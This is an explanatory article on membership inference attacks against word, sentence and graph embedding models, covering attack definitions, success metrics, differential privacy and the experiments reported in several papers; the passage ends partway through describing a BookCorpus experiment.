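# Membership inference against word and graph embedding models

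## What membership inference is and how embedding models are trained

Membership inference means working out whether a particular piece of data was used to train a machine learning model. Embedding models turn words, sentences or the nodes of a graph into vectors, called embeddings, with the aim of giving similar things similar vectors. Other programs use embeddings for search, classification and recommendation. Organisations sometimes share or publish embeddings even when they would hesitate to share the underlying data, assuming that the vectors reveal little about it.

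*Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding* (Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar, 2020) gives the example of a graph of a disease outbreak. Each node is a person, the node's features are that person's symptoms, and the edges show how the disease passed between people. A model trained on this graph can help predict who else has the disease. But an outsider who establishes that a person's node was in the training graph learns something about that person's health.

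*Membership Inference Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Olatunji, Nejdl and Khosla, 2021) describes a hypothetical researcher who trains a model on the social connections among people infected with COVID-19. Everyone in the training data is infected, so identifying someone as a member reveals their infection, even if the model uses no medical features. Membership inference also matters legally, because the European Data Protection Board cites it in its guidance on when a model counts as anonymous, as *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (Lassila, Östman and colleagues, 2025) notes.

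*Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) distinguishes membership inference from two other attacks. In embedding inversion, the attacker tries to recover an input's words from its vector, whether or not the model trained on them. In attribute inference, the attacker tries to infer a trait of the input, such as who wrote a sentence.

### A game with a secret coin

Membership inference is usually defined as a game. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) set out the game, and later papers reused it with small changes. A challenger draws a training set from some population and trains the target model on it. Items in the training set are members, and all other items are non-members. The challenger then secretly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the challenger picks a random item from the training set, and if it lands tails,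 the challenger draws a fresh item from the population. The attacker receives the item, queries the model, and guesses how the coin landed.

Yeom and colleagues have the challenger draw the fresh item from the whole population, which leaves a tiny chance of drawing a member again. They accept this because the item alone then gives no clue about the coin, so any success above guessing has to come through the model. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, require a true non-member, which is nearly equivalent for a large population. The game would no longer be a valid test of the model if members and non-members came from different sources, such as older and newer texts, because an attacker could then win without querying the model.

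In Lassila and colleagues' setup for graphs, the challenger samples part of a large graph and trains only on that part. The attacker then gets the entire graph, the node whose membership is in question, and unlimited queries. Lassila and colleagues justify favoring the attacker this way by arguing that a privacy audit should assume a strong attacker.

In nearly every attack, the attacker computes a score for the item and compares it with a threshold to decide whether the item is a member. The simplest score is the model's loss on the item, which for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so a low loss suggests a member. An attacker who does not know the correct class can instead use the confidence score, which is the largest of the class probabilities. Word and sentence embedding models have no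 classes, and the attacker often has no loss to inspect for a single record. Attacks on these models instead use a similarity score such as cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Overfitting, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data, only partly explains membership inference. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference, but they also constructed a training algorithm that produces models that barely overfit and still reveal exactly which items they were trained on. Olatunji and colleagues report that graph models that generalise well can still leak a lot of membership information, which they attribute to the graph structure encoded in the model.

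The attacker still has to find the threshold without knowing any of the target's members. A common way round this is the shadow model, a model that the attacker trains on data of known membership in order to learn how members and non-members differ. Olatunji and colleagues describe three phases:

1. The attacker trains the shadow model on one part of a data set that resembles the target's training data, and holds the other part back.
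2. The attacker queries the shadow model with both parts and uses its answers, now with correct labels of "member" and "non-member", to train a small classifier, the attack model.
3. The attacker queries the target model about the item in question and feeds the answer to the attack model.

The weak point of this design is its assumption that the attacker's data resemble the target's training data. Several of the experiments on graphs test what happens when the attacker's data come from a different source. Lassila and colleagues call attacks of this design classifier-based and contrast them with statistic-based attacks, which use no attack model and compare the target's behaviour on an item directly with a statistic computed from shadow models.

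Attacks also differ in what the attacker can access. The attacker may receive the embedding itself, a prediction vector (the probabilities that a classifier gives to each class), or only the predicted label. "Black-box" access means that the attacker can only query the model, and "white-box" access means that the attacker can see its internals. Papers apply these terms to embeddings differently. Song and Raghunathan count obtaining an embedding from a sentence encoder as black-box access, because the embedding is the encoder's ordinary output. Duddu and colleagues count obtaining one from a graph classifier as white-box access, because there the embedding is an intermediate result on the way to the prediction. It is therefore safer to check what the attacker receives in each case than to rely on the terms.

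Label-only access gives an attacker the least information of these, but an attack is still possible. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) covers attackers who see only the predicted class but can test how the model classifies altered copies of the item. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Node-Level Graph Neural Networks* (2022) applies the same restriction to graph nodes.

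### Measuring success

Suppose an attack correctly flags 55% of the members and wrongly flags 25% of the non-members. Its true positive rate is 0.55, its false positive rate is 0.25, and its advantage is the difference, 0.30. Random guessing has an advantage of 0, and a perfect attack has an advantage of 1. The advantage can also be calculated from the coin game, where this attacker guesses right 65% of the time, as twice 0.65 minus one, which is again 0.30.

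Advantage does not depend on how many of the candidates are members, but the worth of an accusation does. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, therefore add precision, the share of accusations that are correct:

precision = TPR / (TPR + γ · FPR), with γ = (1 − p) / p

Here TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, and p is the share of members among the candidates, so γ is the number of non-members per member. If half of 10,000 candidates are members, the attack flags 2,750 members and 1,250 non-members, so about 69% of the candidates it flags are members. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, the same attack flags 55 members and 2,475 non-members, and the share falls to about 2%.

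| Share of members among 10,000 candidates | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Advantage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2,750 | 1,250 | 0.30 | about 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 55 | 2,475 | 0.30 | about 2% |

Jayaraman and colleagues think non-members usually far outnumber members. In an epidemic, for example, the members might be the patients admitted to a hospital and the non-members everyone else in the city. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* gives a counterexample: an attacker may know that someone took part in one of two medical studies, on different conditions, without knowing which, and then even odds are the right starting point. That seems correct for this case, but such an attacker already knows a great deal. Most experiments on embeddings use equal or nearly equal numbers of members and non-members, so readers have to supply a realistic base rate themselves.

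Loosening the threshold raises both rates, because the attack identifies more members but also mislabels more non-members as members. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds, and the area under it (AUC) is a popular summary. The AUC equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

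Carlini and colleagues object to accuracy and AUC because both are averages. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses on the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have the same balanced accuracy, but only the first harms anyone. In a real test on an image classifier, the simple loss attack reached 60% balanced accuracy. However, it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its member predictions should have been most reliable. The attack could recognise non-members, since it was always right on the 1% with the highest loss.

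They recommend measuring the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, for instance the share of members an attack finds while flagging at most one non-member in a thousand. The loss attack scored 0% on this measure. The base-rate arithmetic supports their choice. An attack that finds only 10% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% has an advantage of 0.099, a third of that in the worked example. But if one candidate in a hundred is a member, about half of the candidates it flags are members, compared with 2% in the worked example.

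Some papers, including *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (Khosla, 2026), report the attacker's largest advantage over all thresholds. This is a fair way to compare settings, but it somewhat overstates how well a real attacker would do, because a real attacker has to fix the threshold before knowing which examples were in the training data.

### Differential privacy

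The formal guarantee against membership inference is differential privacy. It limits how much any one record can change the outcome of training. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ by one record and any set O of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a small budget means strong privacy. The number δ is a small allowance for failure. Engineers usually get the guarantee by clipping each training example's contribution to the model's updates and adding random noise.

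When δ = 0, no attack in the coin game can have a true positive rate more than exp(ε) times its false positive rate. The attack from the worked example has a ratio of 0.55 to 0.25, or 2.2, so it is impossible against a model with ε below about 0.79. Yeom and colleagues proved that the advantage is at most exp(ε) − 1. This bound rules out nothing once ε passes 0.69, because it then exceeds 1, the largest possible advantage. Jayaraman and colleagues tightened the bound, lowering it from 1.72 to 0.46 at ε = 1.

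Larger privacy budgets give much weaker guarantees. At ε = 5, with a false positive rate of 1%, the tighter bound still allows an advantage of 0.98. Jayaraman and colleagues remark that a model is rarely useful at the small budgets where the guarantee is meaningful, so researchers still measure attacks. Researchers also use successful attacks as evidence of how large ε must be, but Khosla shows that this audit is unreliable on graphs because training and test nodes depend on one another.

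### How word and sentence embeddings learn

The trace a member could leave in an embedding depends on how training changes the vectors. The best-known training method for words is skip-gram, often called Word2Vec after its software. The version described here comes from *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013).

A window slides over the text. Take the five words "doctors gave Maria insulin yesterday", with "Maria" in the centre and two words on either side. Skip-gram tries to predict each of the four context words from the central one. Doing this exactly would mean computing a probability for every word in the vocabulary at every step, and a vocabulary can run to millions of words. Negative sampling replaces this with an easier problem, which is to tell the true context word from a few random ones. For a central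 word w and a true context word c, training maximises

log σ(u(c) · v(w)) + log σ(−u(n₁) · v(w)) + … + log σ(−u(nₖ) · v(w))

Every word has two vectors, v as a centre word and u as a context word. The dot is the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The words n₁ to nₖ are the random words, called negatives, and in practice the objective averages over many draws of them. Mikolov and colleagues use 5 to 20 negatives for small training sets and 2 to 5 for large ones. They draw the negatives in proportion to word frequency raised to the power 3/4, so that rare words come up somewhat more often than in the text.

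The first term grows when "Maria" and "insulin" move closer together, and the others grow when "Maria" moves away from the random words. Training on a window therefore pulls its centre and context words a little closer, so an attacker can test whether a window was in the training data by checking how similar its words' vectors are.

The strength of that pull depends on the words. Mikolov and colleagues observe that the vectors of frequent words hardly change after several million examples. They also discard many occurrences of frequent words before training, each with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's frequency and t is about 0.00001. For a word that makes up a thousandth of the text, only one occurrence in ten remains. All occurrences of rare words remain, and each is a larger share of the vector's training data. A window containing an unusual name should therefore leave a much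 clearer trace than a window of common words.

GloVe, the main alternative, does not train on windows one at a time. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, first count, over the whole corpus, how often word j occurs in the context of word i. Calling this count Xᵢⱼ, they then fit vectors and offsets b that minimise

Σᵢⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) · (wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

The inner product of two word vectors should match the logarithm of X, the number of times the two words occur together, up to an offset for each word. The weight f is 0 when X is 0, rises as (X/100) to the power 3/4, and stays at 1 once X reaches 100.

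The logarithm matters for membership because one more co-occurrence changes the target of the fit much more for a rare pair than for a common one. Raising a count from 1 to 2 moves the target by 0.69, while raising it from 1,000 to 1,001 moves it by 0.001. The rare pair has a lower weight, about 0.05 compared with 1, but the extra co-occurrence still affects its fit more.

Pennington and colleagues also show that when skip-gram's full objective is summed over the corpus and identical pairs are grouped, it depends on the text only through the same co-occurrence counts. Two corpora with equal counts would thus give the same objective, even if their sentences were arranged differently. This limits any attack that tries to infer whether a particular window was in the training text. If the vectors for the five words about Maria are suspiciously close, that is evidence that the pairs occurred together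 in training, but they could have done so in other windows.

People still train and publish word embeddings, although the technique is old by the standards of machine learning. In July 2025, Stanford NLP, the group that created GloVe, released new vectors, including one set trained on 220 billion tokens with a vocabulary of 1.2 million words.

Sentence embeddings need a network, since nobody can keep a table of all sentences. The network starts from the word vectors, processes them in order or all together, and reduces the result to one vector, often by averaging. Song and Raghunathan concentrate on the dual encoder, which trains on pairs of sentences that belong together, such as a sentence and its successor, or a message and its reply. Writing Φ for the network, a for the first sentence and b for its true partner, training maximises the logarithm of

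P(b | a) = exp(Φ(b) · Φ(a)) / Σₓ exp(Φ(x) · Φ(a))

where x runs over b and a random set of other sentences. This is the logic of negative sampling again, one level up. The two embeddings of a true pair move closer together, and the random sentences move away. What a member leaves behind is again a similarity that is a little too high, this time between two sentences.

### How graph neural networks learn

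A graph neural network (GNN) computes the embedding of a node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. It does so in layers, and each layer has two steps. In the notation of Khosla, slightly simplified, layer ℓ does the following for node i:

zᵢ = AGGREGATE(features of i and of its neighbours after layer ℓ − 1)

new features of i = TRANSFORM(zᵢ)

In the graph convolutional network (GCN), the aggregation for node i is a weighted sum in which neighbour j has weight 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the numbers of neighbours of i and j. The transformation multiplies the sum by a matrix of learned weights and sets negative results to zero. Other architectures mostly change the aggregation. GraphSAGE averages over a random sample of neighbours and keeps the node's own features separate. The graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

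After one layer, a node's vector reflects its direct neighbours, and after two layers, their neighbours as well. Most of the models in these experiments have two layers. Finally, the model multiplies each node's vector by another learned matrix and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the results and scales them to add up to 1. This gives the node's prediction vector. Training adjusts the weights so that labelled nodes get a high probability for their correct class.

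A GNN of this kind has labels and a loss, so the standard attacks carry over more easily than they do for text. But a node has no single prediction. He, Wen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Node-Level Membership Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* that an attacker can submit a node alone or with its surroundings and will get different prediction vectors from the same model. The attack therefore depends on the query graph, meaning the nodes and edges that the attacker supplies.

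A node can be part of the training data even if its label is not. In transductive training, the model works on the full graph from the start and lacks only the labels of some nodes. The unlabelled nodes still pass their features to their neighbours and so help shape the embeddings. He and colleagues consider membership inference trivial in this setting, because the model can only make predictions for nodes that were in its training graph.

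Inductive training uses a subgraph that contains neither the test nodes nor any edge to them, and the trained model can handle nodes it has not seen. This clearly separates members from non-members, which is why He and colleagues, Lassila and colleagues, and Khosla all work in the inductive setting. Lassila and colleagues also chose this setting because the owner of a transductive model mostly uses it in-house to fill in missing labels, so outsiders have little reason to query it.

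Older graph embedding methods use neither labels nor neighbour aggregation. DeepWalk and Node2Vec take random walks along the graph's edges and feed the resulting node sequences to Word2Vec, which treats each walk as a sentence and each node as a word. A window is then a short run of nodes along a walk. These methods produce no prediction vector to attack, and everything said above about skip-gram applies to them.

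### What counts as a member

Embedding models raise a difficulty that image classifiers do not, because a word's presence in the embedding table already shows that it was in the training data. Mikolov and colleagues, for example, dropped every word with fewer than five occurrences and gave vectors to the remaining 692,000, so any word in their table occurred in the text at least five times. Similarly, a node's presence in a DeepWalk embedding shows that it was in the training graph, and nearly the same holds for a transductive GNN.

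Each study therefore has to choose some other unit. Song and Raghunathan test windows of words in context. For sentence encoders they test pairs of sentences, and they also test larger bodies of text, such as a book, that contain many contexts. For a company's internal language model, the unit might be a person's mailbox. For graphs, *A Survey on Privacy in Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) allows for a node, an edge or a subgraph, and the sensible choice depends on the task. If the model recommends friendships, the secret is more likely to be an edge than a node.

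Whether a record is a single window or a whole book affects an attack's measured success. A window gives the attacker one weak signal, while a book gives thousands, and if the signals were independent, averaging n of them would shrink the noise by a factor of √n. An attack that is close to useless on windows can therefore succeed on books even if the model leaks no more per window. The choice of record also determines what a differential privacy guarantee covers, because the guarantee is defined for one record. A guarantee with a small ε for a single window is much weaker for a person whose emails fill ten thousand windows.

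## Testing a five-word window by the similarity of its words

A word embedding is a table with one vector per word, so an attacker looking for traces of a particular piece of text has to examine the vectors' relative positions. Song and Raghunathan built a simple test of this kind, in which the attacker has the table and a window of five consecutive words and tries to determine whether that window occurred in the training text.

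They also assume that the attacker already knows whether a small amount of text was in the training data. They consider this realistic because much training text comes from the internet, where an attacker can plant sentences or pay to have some labelled. Someone who contributed to a jointly trained model would also know part of its training data.

### Why similarity replaces the loss

Song and Raghunathan test a window by the similarity of its words rather than by its loss, because Word2Vec only approximates the loss during training, through negative sampling, and they judged it inefficient to compute the exact loss over the whole vocabulary. The loss would otherwise have been a good choice, since earlier work on classifiers had suggested that comparing it with a threshold is optimal under certain assumptions and, in practice, competitive with more elaborate attacks.

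With 100,000 words and 100 dimensions, the exact loss for one pair takes only about ten million multiplications, so the amount of computation matters mostly to an attacker with very many windows to test. A stronger reason to use similarity instead is that the loss requires vectors for both central words and context words. Levy and Goldberg note in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that people typically use the central-word vectors and ignore the context-word vectors. An attacker who receives only the central-word vectors cannot compute the loss.

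The similarity test has four steps:

1. Look up the vectors of the five words.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the central word and each of the other four.
3. Average the four numbers.
4. Answer "member" if the average reaches a threshold, and "non-member" otherwise.

In the earlier window "doctors gave Maria insulin yesterday", using invented numbers, the cosine of "Maria" might be 0.34 with "doctors", 0.21 with "gave", 0.46 with "insulin" and 0.19 with "yesterday". The average is 0.30, which is above a threshold of 0.25, so the attacker concludes that the window was in the training text. The attack needs no shadow model and no further queries once the attacker has the table.

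### The Wikipedia experiment

Song and Raghunathan collected nearly 150,000 Wikipedia articles, trained embeddings on half of them and took non-member windows from the other half. They used Word2Vec, GloVe and FastText, all with 100 dimensions. FastText is similar to Word2Vec but also learns vectors for fragments of words. They trained Word2Vec and FastText for five passes over the text, with 25 negatives for each true pair, and GloVe for 50 iterations.

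They expected rare words to be more prone to memorisation, so they grouped the test windows by the frequency of the central word and ran the attack on each group separately. For the most frequent central words, the advantage was below 0.1, which they describe as almost no memorisation. It rose to roughly 0.3 as the central word became rarer.

FastText resisted the attack best. Song and Raghunathan suggest this may be because it works with parts of words. This is plausible because a rare name such as "Mariana" shares fragments with "Maria", "Marian" and "Diana", so windows about other people also move its vector, and any one window about Mariana has a smaller share of the influence on it. A direct test would have to vary how much FastText relies on fragments.

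Part of the measured advantage of 0.3 could come from recognising the article rather than the window. Song and Raghunathan split the data by article, and a rare word often belongs to one subject. A window from an article about an obscure village will score high if the model trained on that article, but it might also score high if that window had been deleted before training, because the same words recur in the sentences around it. Removing single windows from articles that stay in the training set would separate the two effects.

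The membership labels are less reliable for common words. A stock five-word phrase can occur in both halves of Wikipedia, in which case a window from the held-out half was also in the training text. This overlap may explain part of the attack's weakness on frequent words, although the count argument below predicts a weak result even without it.

### Why one more occurrence matters for a rare pair

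Levy and Goldberg worked out what skip-gram with negative sampling would converge to if its vectors had enough dimensions to fit every pair of words independently. For a central word w and a context word c, the inner product of the two vectors would be

v(w) · u(c) = log( #(w,c) · |D| / (#(w) · #(c)) ) − log k

Here #(w,c) is the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) is the number of pairs with w as the centre word, #(c) is the number of pairs with c as the context word, |D| is the total number of pairs, and k is the number of negatives. The first logarithm, which linguists call pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance.

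For a pair seen 1,000 times, one more occurrence raises this target by only about 0.001, as in GloVe. That change is too small to detect in vectors that also depend on random starting values and random negative samples.

Suppose the training text yields 100 million pairs, of which 40 contain a rare surname and 4,000 contain "insulin". By chance, the two words would be paired 40 × 4,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.0016 times. If they are paired once, that is 625 times as often as chance predicts, and with 25 negatives the target is log 625 − log 25, or about 3.2. Without the single window that pairs them, the formula contains the logarithm of zero and the target is minus infinity.

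Actual training never reaches minus infinity, because it pushes two words apart only when it draws one as a negative for the other. For this pair the expected number of such draws is 25 × 0.0016 = 0.04 per pass. (Levy and Goldberg's derivation draws negatives in proportion to word frequency. Raising the frequency to the usual power of 3/4 changes the number but not the argument.) The position of an unseen rare pair therefore depends mostly on the two words' other contexts, and a single real occurrence pulls the words together with almost no negative draws to push them apart. GloVe behaves similarly, since a pair with a count of zero has no term in its objective and the first joint occurrence adds one.

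This fits the direction of the Wikipedia results, and the same theory may also explain why the advantage stops near 0.3. Hundred-dimensional vectors cannot fit every pair exactly. Levy and Goldberg show that errors on frequent pairs add more to the loss than errors on infrequent ones, so training fits rare pairs less accurately, even though they could leave a larger trace. In their trial on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, 100-dimensional skip-gram vectors ended between 8% and 39% away from the best possible value of the objective, depending on the number of negative samples.

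### What the cosine between two published vectors measures

The formula above concerns the product of a central-word vector and a context vector, whereas Song and Raghunathan's test compares two vectors of the same kind. The difference is not visible in their notation because they use one symbol for both kinds of vector in the training objective.

In *word2vec Explained*, Goldberg and Levy (2014) suggest a reason for keeping two sets of vectors. A word rarely occurs in its own context, so a model should give "dog" a low probability as a neighbour of "dog". If each word had only one vector, the dot product of that vector with itself would have to be low, which they regard as impossible.

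Training on the window about Maria therefore pulls the central-word vector of "Maria" towards the context vector of "insulin". The central-word vectors of "Maria" and "insulin" become similar only indirectly, because both move towards the context vectors of the nearby words they share, "doctors", "gave" and "yesterday". Goldberg and Levy themselves call the claim that words with shared contexts end up similar "very hand-wavy".

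Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2020) provide evidence on this point in *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings*. They trained embeddings on 400,000 doctors' consultation notes after deleting 99% of the patients' names, to imitate imperfect anonymisation software. Parts of 650 full names remained. The researchers ranked pairs of these first names and surnames by cosine distance and checked how many of the 600 closest pairs were one person's first name and surname. They repeated this with different window settings and three training methods, including continuous bag of words (CBOW), the Word2Vec variant that predicts the central word from its context.

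| Window setting | Skip-gram | CBOW | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 17 | 8 |
| 3 | 369 | 265 | 158 |
| 5 | 393 | 323 | 278 |
| 9 | 411 | 340 | 323 |

*Pairs out of the closest 600 that belonged to one person's name, in the experiment of Abdalla and colleagues.*

The detour predicts the jump between the first two rows. At a setting of 1, an adjacent first name and surname are each other's context but share no other neighbours, and the cosine finds few of the true pairs. From 3 upwards they share most of their surroundings, and the cosine finds far more, although at 3 only skip-gram gets more than half of its 600 right. The result shows that cosine can match rare words that belong together. But this task is easier than the window test, because the parts of a name nearly always appear together.

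GloVe may be a partial exception to the mismatch. Pennington and colleagues use the sum of a word's two vectors as its final embedding. The product of two such sums expands into four terms, two of which GloVe fitted to the co-occurrence counts, so the embedding does contain the direct trace. But GloVe did worst of the three methods at a setting of 1, so the direct trace may be weak for rare names.

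Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the vectors, which the training objective uses. The tested window also differs from the text that trained the central word. Goldberg and Levy explain that the window setting in the Word2Vec software is the maximum number of words on each side, and that the software picks the number used for each central word at random between one and that maximum. Song and Raghunathan used a setting of 5. If it had its usual meaning, a word next to the centre always counted as context, a word two places away counted four times out of five, and words outside the five-word window sometimes counted. The software also discards frequent words before it forms windows, which brings more distant words within range.

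Song and Raghunathan's attacker has only the table of word vectors. An attacker with the complete trained model, including the context vectors, could avoid most of these problems by computing a single inner product, v("Maria") · u("insulin").

### Similar words and repeated pairs

Even a perfect measure of association would not show whether a window was in the training text, because words that belong together have similar vectors whether or not it was. If "patients" replaces "Maria" in the example, the four cosines might be 0.61, 0.33, 0.55 and 0.19. Their average is 0.42, well above that for Maria, because the training text contains thousands of sentences about doctors, patients and insulin. The sentence "doctors gave patients insulin yesterday" may not be one of them. A threshold low enough to flag the window about Maria would also flag this one.

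Sorting by the frequency of the central word reduces the problem, since it avoids comparing "Maria" with "patients", but does not remove it. Two equally rare words can differ in how predictable their neighbouring words are. The name of an enzyme will be close to the vocabulary of biochemistry in any text, while a surname has no typical neighbours. One remedy would be to train a second embedding on other text and measure how much higher the window scores in the target than in this reference. Song and Raghunathan's word attack instead uses the raw similarity.

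The score also depends only on which pairs are in the window, so shuffling the four context words doesn't change it. If the training text contained "doctors refused Maria insulin yesterday", then three of the four pairs in "doctors gave Maria insulin yesterday" occurred together in the text, and the second window will probably score high too. The attacker would then accept a sentence that was never in the text and reports the opposite of what happened.

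Abdalla and colleagues found that patients' names were, on average, farther from the patients' own diagnoses than from other people's, with all three training methods and under every setting they tried. They had expected the opposite, since a patient's name and diagnosis often appear in the same note. They call the result perplexing and tentatively suggest that names cluster tightly together and seldom fall within the same window as the diagnosis. Common diagnoses, which occur near many names, would then move towards the cluster, while rarer ones would stay away. Closeness is therefore poor evidence that two words appeared in the same document, though this does not contradict the window attack, which concerns words at most two places from the centre.

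The same study does support the finding about rare words, since the gap between a patient's own diagnoses and everyone else's was smaller for more frequent names.

### Objections from a later attack

Mahloujifar, Inan and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference on Word Embedding and Beyond*, present an attack that uses distances between word pairs to test whether a person's emails were in the training text. They object that the window attack works only on windows with a rare central word, so the attacker has to know the training text well enough to find such words. This seems only partly right, because an attacker interested in a particular person starts from that person's name, and a surname that is unusual in one large body of text is usually unusual in another. The objection has more force for people with common names, and for an attacker who wants to learn about a whole document and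 has no particular word in mind.

They also point out that Song and Raghunathan do not establish how common the vulnerable windows are in real data. The answer depends on how one reads the frequency bands. If each band holds a tenth of the vocabulary, the rarest band covers only a tiny part of running text, because a small number of words make up most of any text. If each band holds a tenth of the windows, many more windows are exposed.

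Mahloujifar and colleagues also consider the definition of membership too closely tied to a string of fixed size, and do not see how it would apply to inputs of different lengths, such as emails. The averaging step accepts any number of context words, but the attack lacks a rule for choosing the central word of an email and a threshold that stays valid across lengths, since an average of two cosines varies more than an average of ten. Song and Raghunathan average over longer texts only in their separate attack on sentence embeddings.

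Mahloujifar and colleagues observe that Song and Raghunathan do not explain how to set the threshold, and suspect that doing so would take shadow models. The attacker could instead set it using the text of known membership that Song and Raghunathan grant, because choosing one number does not take many examples. But they list this text as an input only for their attack on books, not for the word attack. If they chose the best threshold for each frequency band after seeing the results, 0.3 is somewhat optimistic, and an attacker with one threshold for all bands would probably do worse still.

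Mahloujifar and colleagues wrongly describe the score as the average cosine over all word pairs in the window. A window of five words has ten pairs, and Song and Raghunathan's algorithm uses only the four that include the central word. A later survey, *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), restates the algorithm with only those four. The other six pairs do not involve "Maria", so including them would dilute the signal from the one rare word with similarities such as the one between "gave" and "yesterday".

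### Work since 2020

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the window attack or a stronger test for single windows in word embeddings. The figure of roughly 0.3 therefore rests on one experiment with one collection of articles. Later researchers have mostly studied a different question or a different kind of model.

Hayet, Yao and Luo (2022), in *Invernet*, tried to infer which words had occurred near each other in a private text. In their scenario, a company publishes word vectors, a customer continues training them on private documents, and the company later obtains the customer's version. Because the company still has its original vectors and training data, it can simulate the customer's training many times on samples of its own articles, and train a neural network to infer which co-occurrences caused a given change in the vectors.

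This method reached an average AUC of 0.79 on two collections of news articles, compared with 0.61 for a simple logistic regression. Having the vectors from before and after the private training removes much of the difficulty with words that are similar anyway, because the attacker can see what the private text changed, but few attackers have both sets of vectors. Hayet and colleagues also found their method more confident about frequent words than about infrequent ones, whereas the Wikipedia experiment found the reverse. The two results are compatible because the attacks test different things. Hayet and colleagues test whether two words appeared together at all in the private text, and a frequent word provides more evidence about which words usually appear near it. A window attack tests for a single co-occurrence, which is easiest to detect when there were few others.

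The paper also includes a membership test in which the attacker has to recognise the true private document among five candidates. The hit rate was 60% in the largest trial. But under the paper's written definition, a hit only requires the true document to match better than at least two of the four false ones. Random guessing would achieve that 60% of the time, so the result is hard to count as evidence of a working attack.

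The recent method closest to the similarity test is for models that place two kinds of data, such as text and images, in one space. *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (2026) presents a way to test whether such a model has memorised a person's details, without showing it the person's picture. From each of several random starting points, the auditor searches for an embedding that matches the text about the person, then measures the average cosine similarity of these embeddings to the text's embedding and how widely the results of the different runs are scattered.

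To decide what counts as unusual, the auditor runs the same procedure on random gibberish, which is certain not to have been in the training data. This provides a baseline without labelled members or shadow models, and would have addressed the complaint about the unexplained threshold. It may not solve the problem of similar words, because gibberish differs from a real description in more than membership. A fair test would also need plausible descriptions of people who were not in the training data.

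## Testing sentence pairs and whole books

A sentence encoder gives a vector for any text, so an attacker who can query it can compare any two sentences. Song and Raghunathan applied their similarity test to dual encoders, which train on consecutive sentences. The attacker embeds two consecutive sentences, takes the dot product of the embeddings, and guesses that the pair was in the training data if the product is high enough.

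Unlike the window score, this score measures the same dot product that training raises, because one network embeds both sentences. It leaves out the other half of the training objective, which pushes random sentences apart, so it doesn't correct for a bland sentence such as "He nodded" that may be fairly close to everything. An attacker could correct for this by embedding a few hundred unrelated sentences and checking how much closer the true neighbour is than they are, which comes close to computing the loss. Song and Raghunathan do not try this.

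They doubt that learning about a single pair would do much harm. They are more concerned about models that train on everything a user has typed, such as the model behind a phone keyboard, where the secret is whether that user's text was in the training data at all. For a longer text of n sentences, the attacker scores each sentence against the next and averages the results:

score = [Φ(x₁) · Φ(x₂) + Φ(x₂) · Φ(x₃) + … + Φ(xₙ₋₁) · Φ(xₙ)] / (n − 1)

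### Learning the similarity from labelled pairs

The plain dot product treats all directions in the embedding space alike, although many of them probably reflect topic and say little about membership. In a second version of the attack, the attacker learns which directions matter by multiplying both embeddings by a projection matrix W before comparing them:

δ′(a, b) = (WᵀΦ(a)) · (WᵀΦ(b))

The attacker fits W on pairs of known membership, with y = 1 for members and y = 0 for non-members, by minimising the cross-entropy

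−[y log δ′ + (1 − y) log(1 − δ′)]

This loss is large when a member pair scores low or a non-member pair scores high. The formula is valid only if δ′ lies between 0 and 1, but a dot product can fall outside that range, so the code presumably applies the logistic function σ first. The attacker learns W from single pairs, even when the target is a book, and then uses the new similarity in the average.

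Song and Raghunathan assume that the attacker has a limited amount of labelled text, but they fitted W on 10% of the training and held-out data. If that means 10% of the whole training set, it is four million sentences. A major participant in a jointly trained model might have that many, but someone who planted a few web pages would not. A small sample would probably not be enough to fit W, since a square W for embeddings with 1,200 dimensions has 1.44 million entries. They do not report how the attack performs with less labelled data.

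*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a membership test for language models. The auditor splits documents into chunks, computes several membership scores for each chunk, and combines the scores by logistic regression. The auditor fits the regression on a small set of documents whose membership is known, then freezes it. The regression has only about one weight per score, so fitting it takes far less labelled text than fitting a large matrix.

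### The BookCorpus experiment

Song and Raghunathan used BookCorpus, a collection of 14,000 books. They sampled 40 million training sentences from half of the books and held out the rest. They trained two dual encoders:

- an LSTM, a network that reads the words in order, with 1,200-dimensional embeddings and one pass over the data
- a three-layer Transformer with 600-dimensional embeddings and five passes

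Each true pair competed against 800 other sentences from the same training batch.

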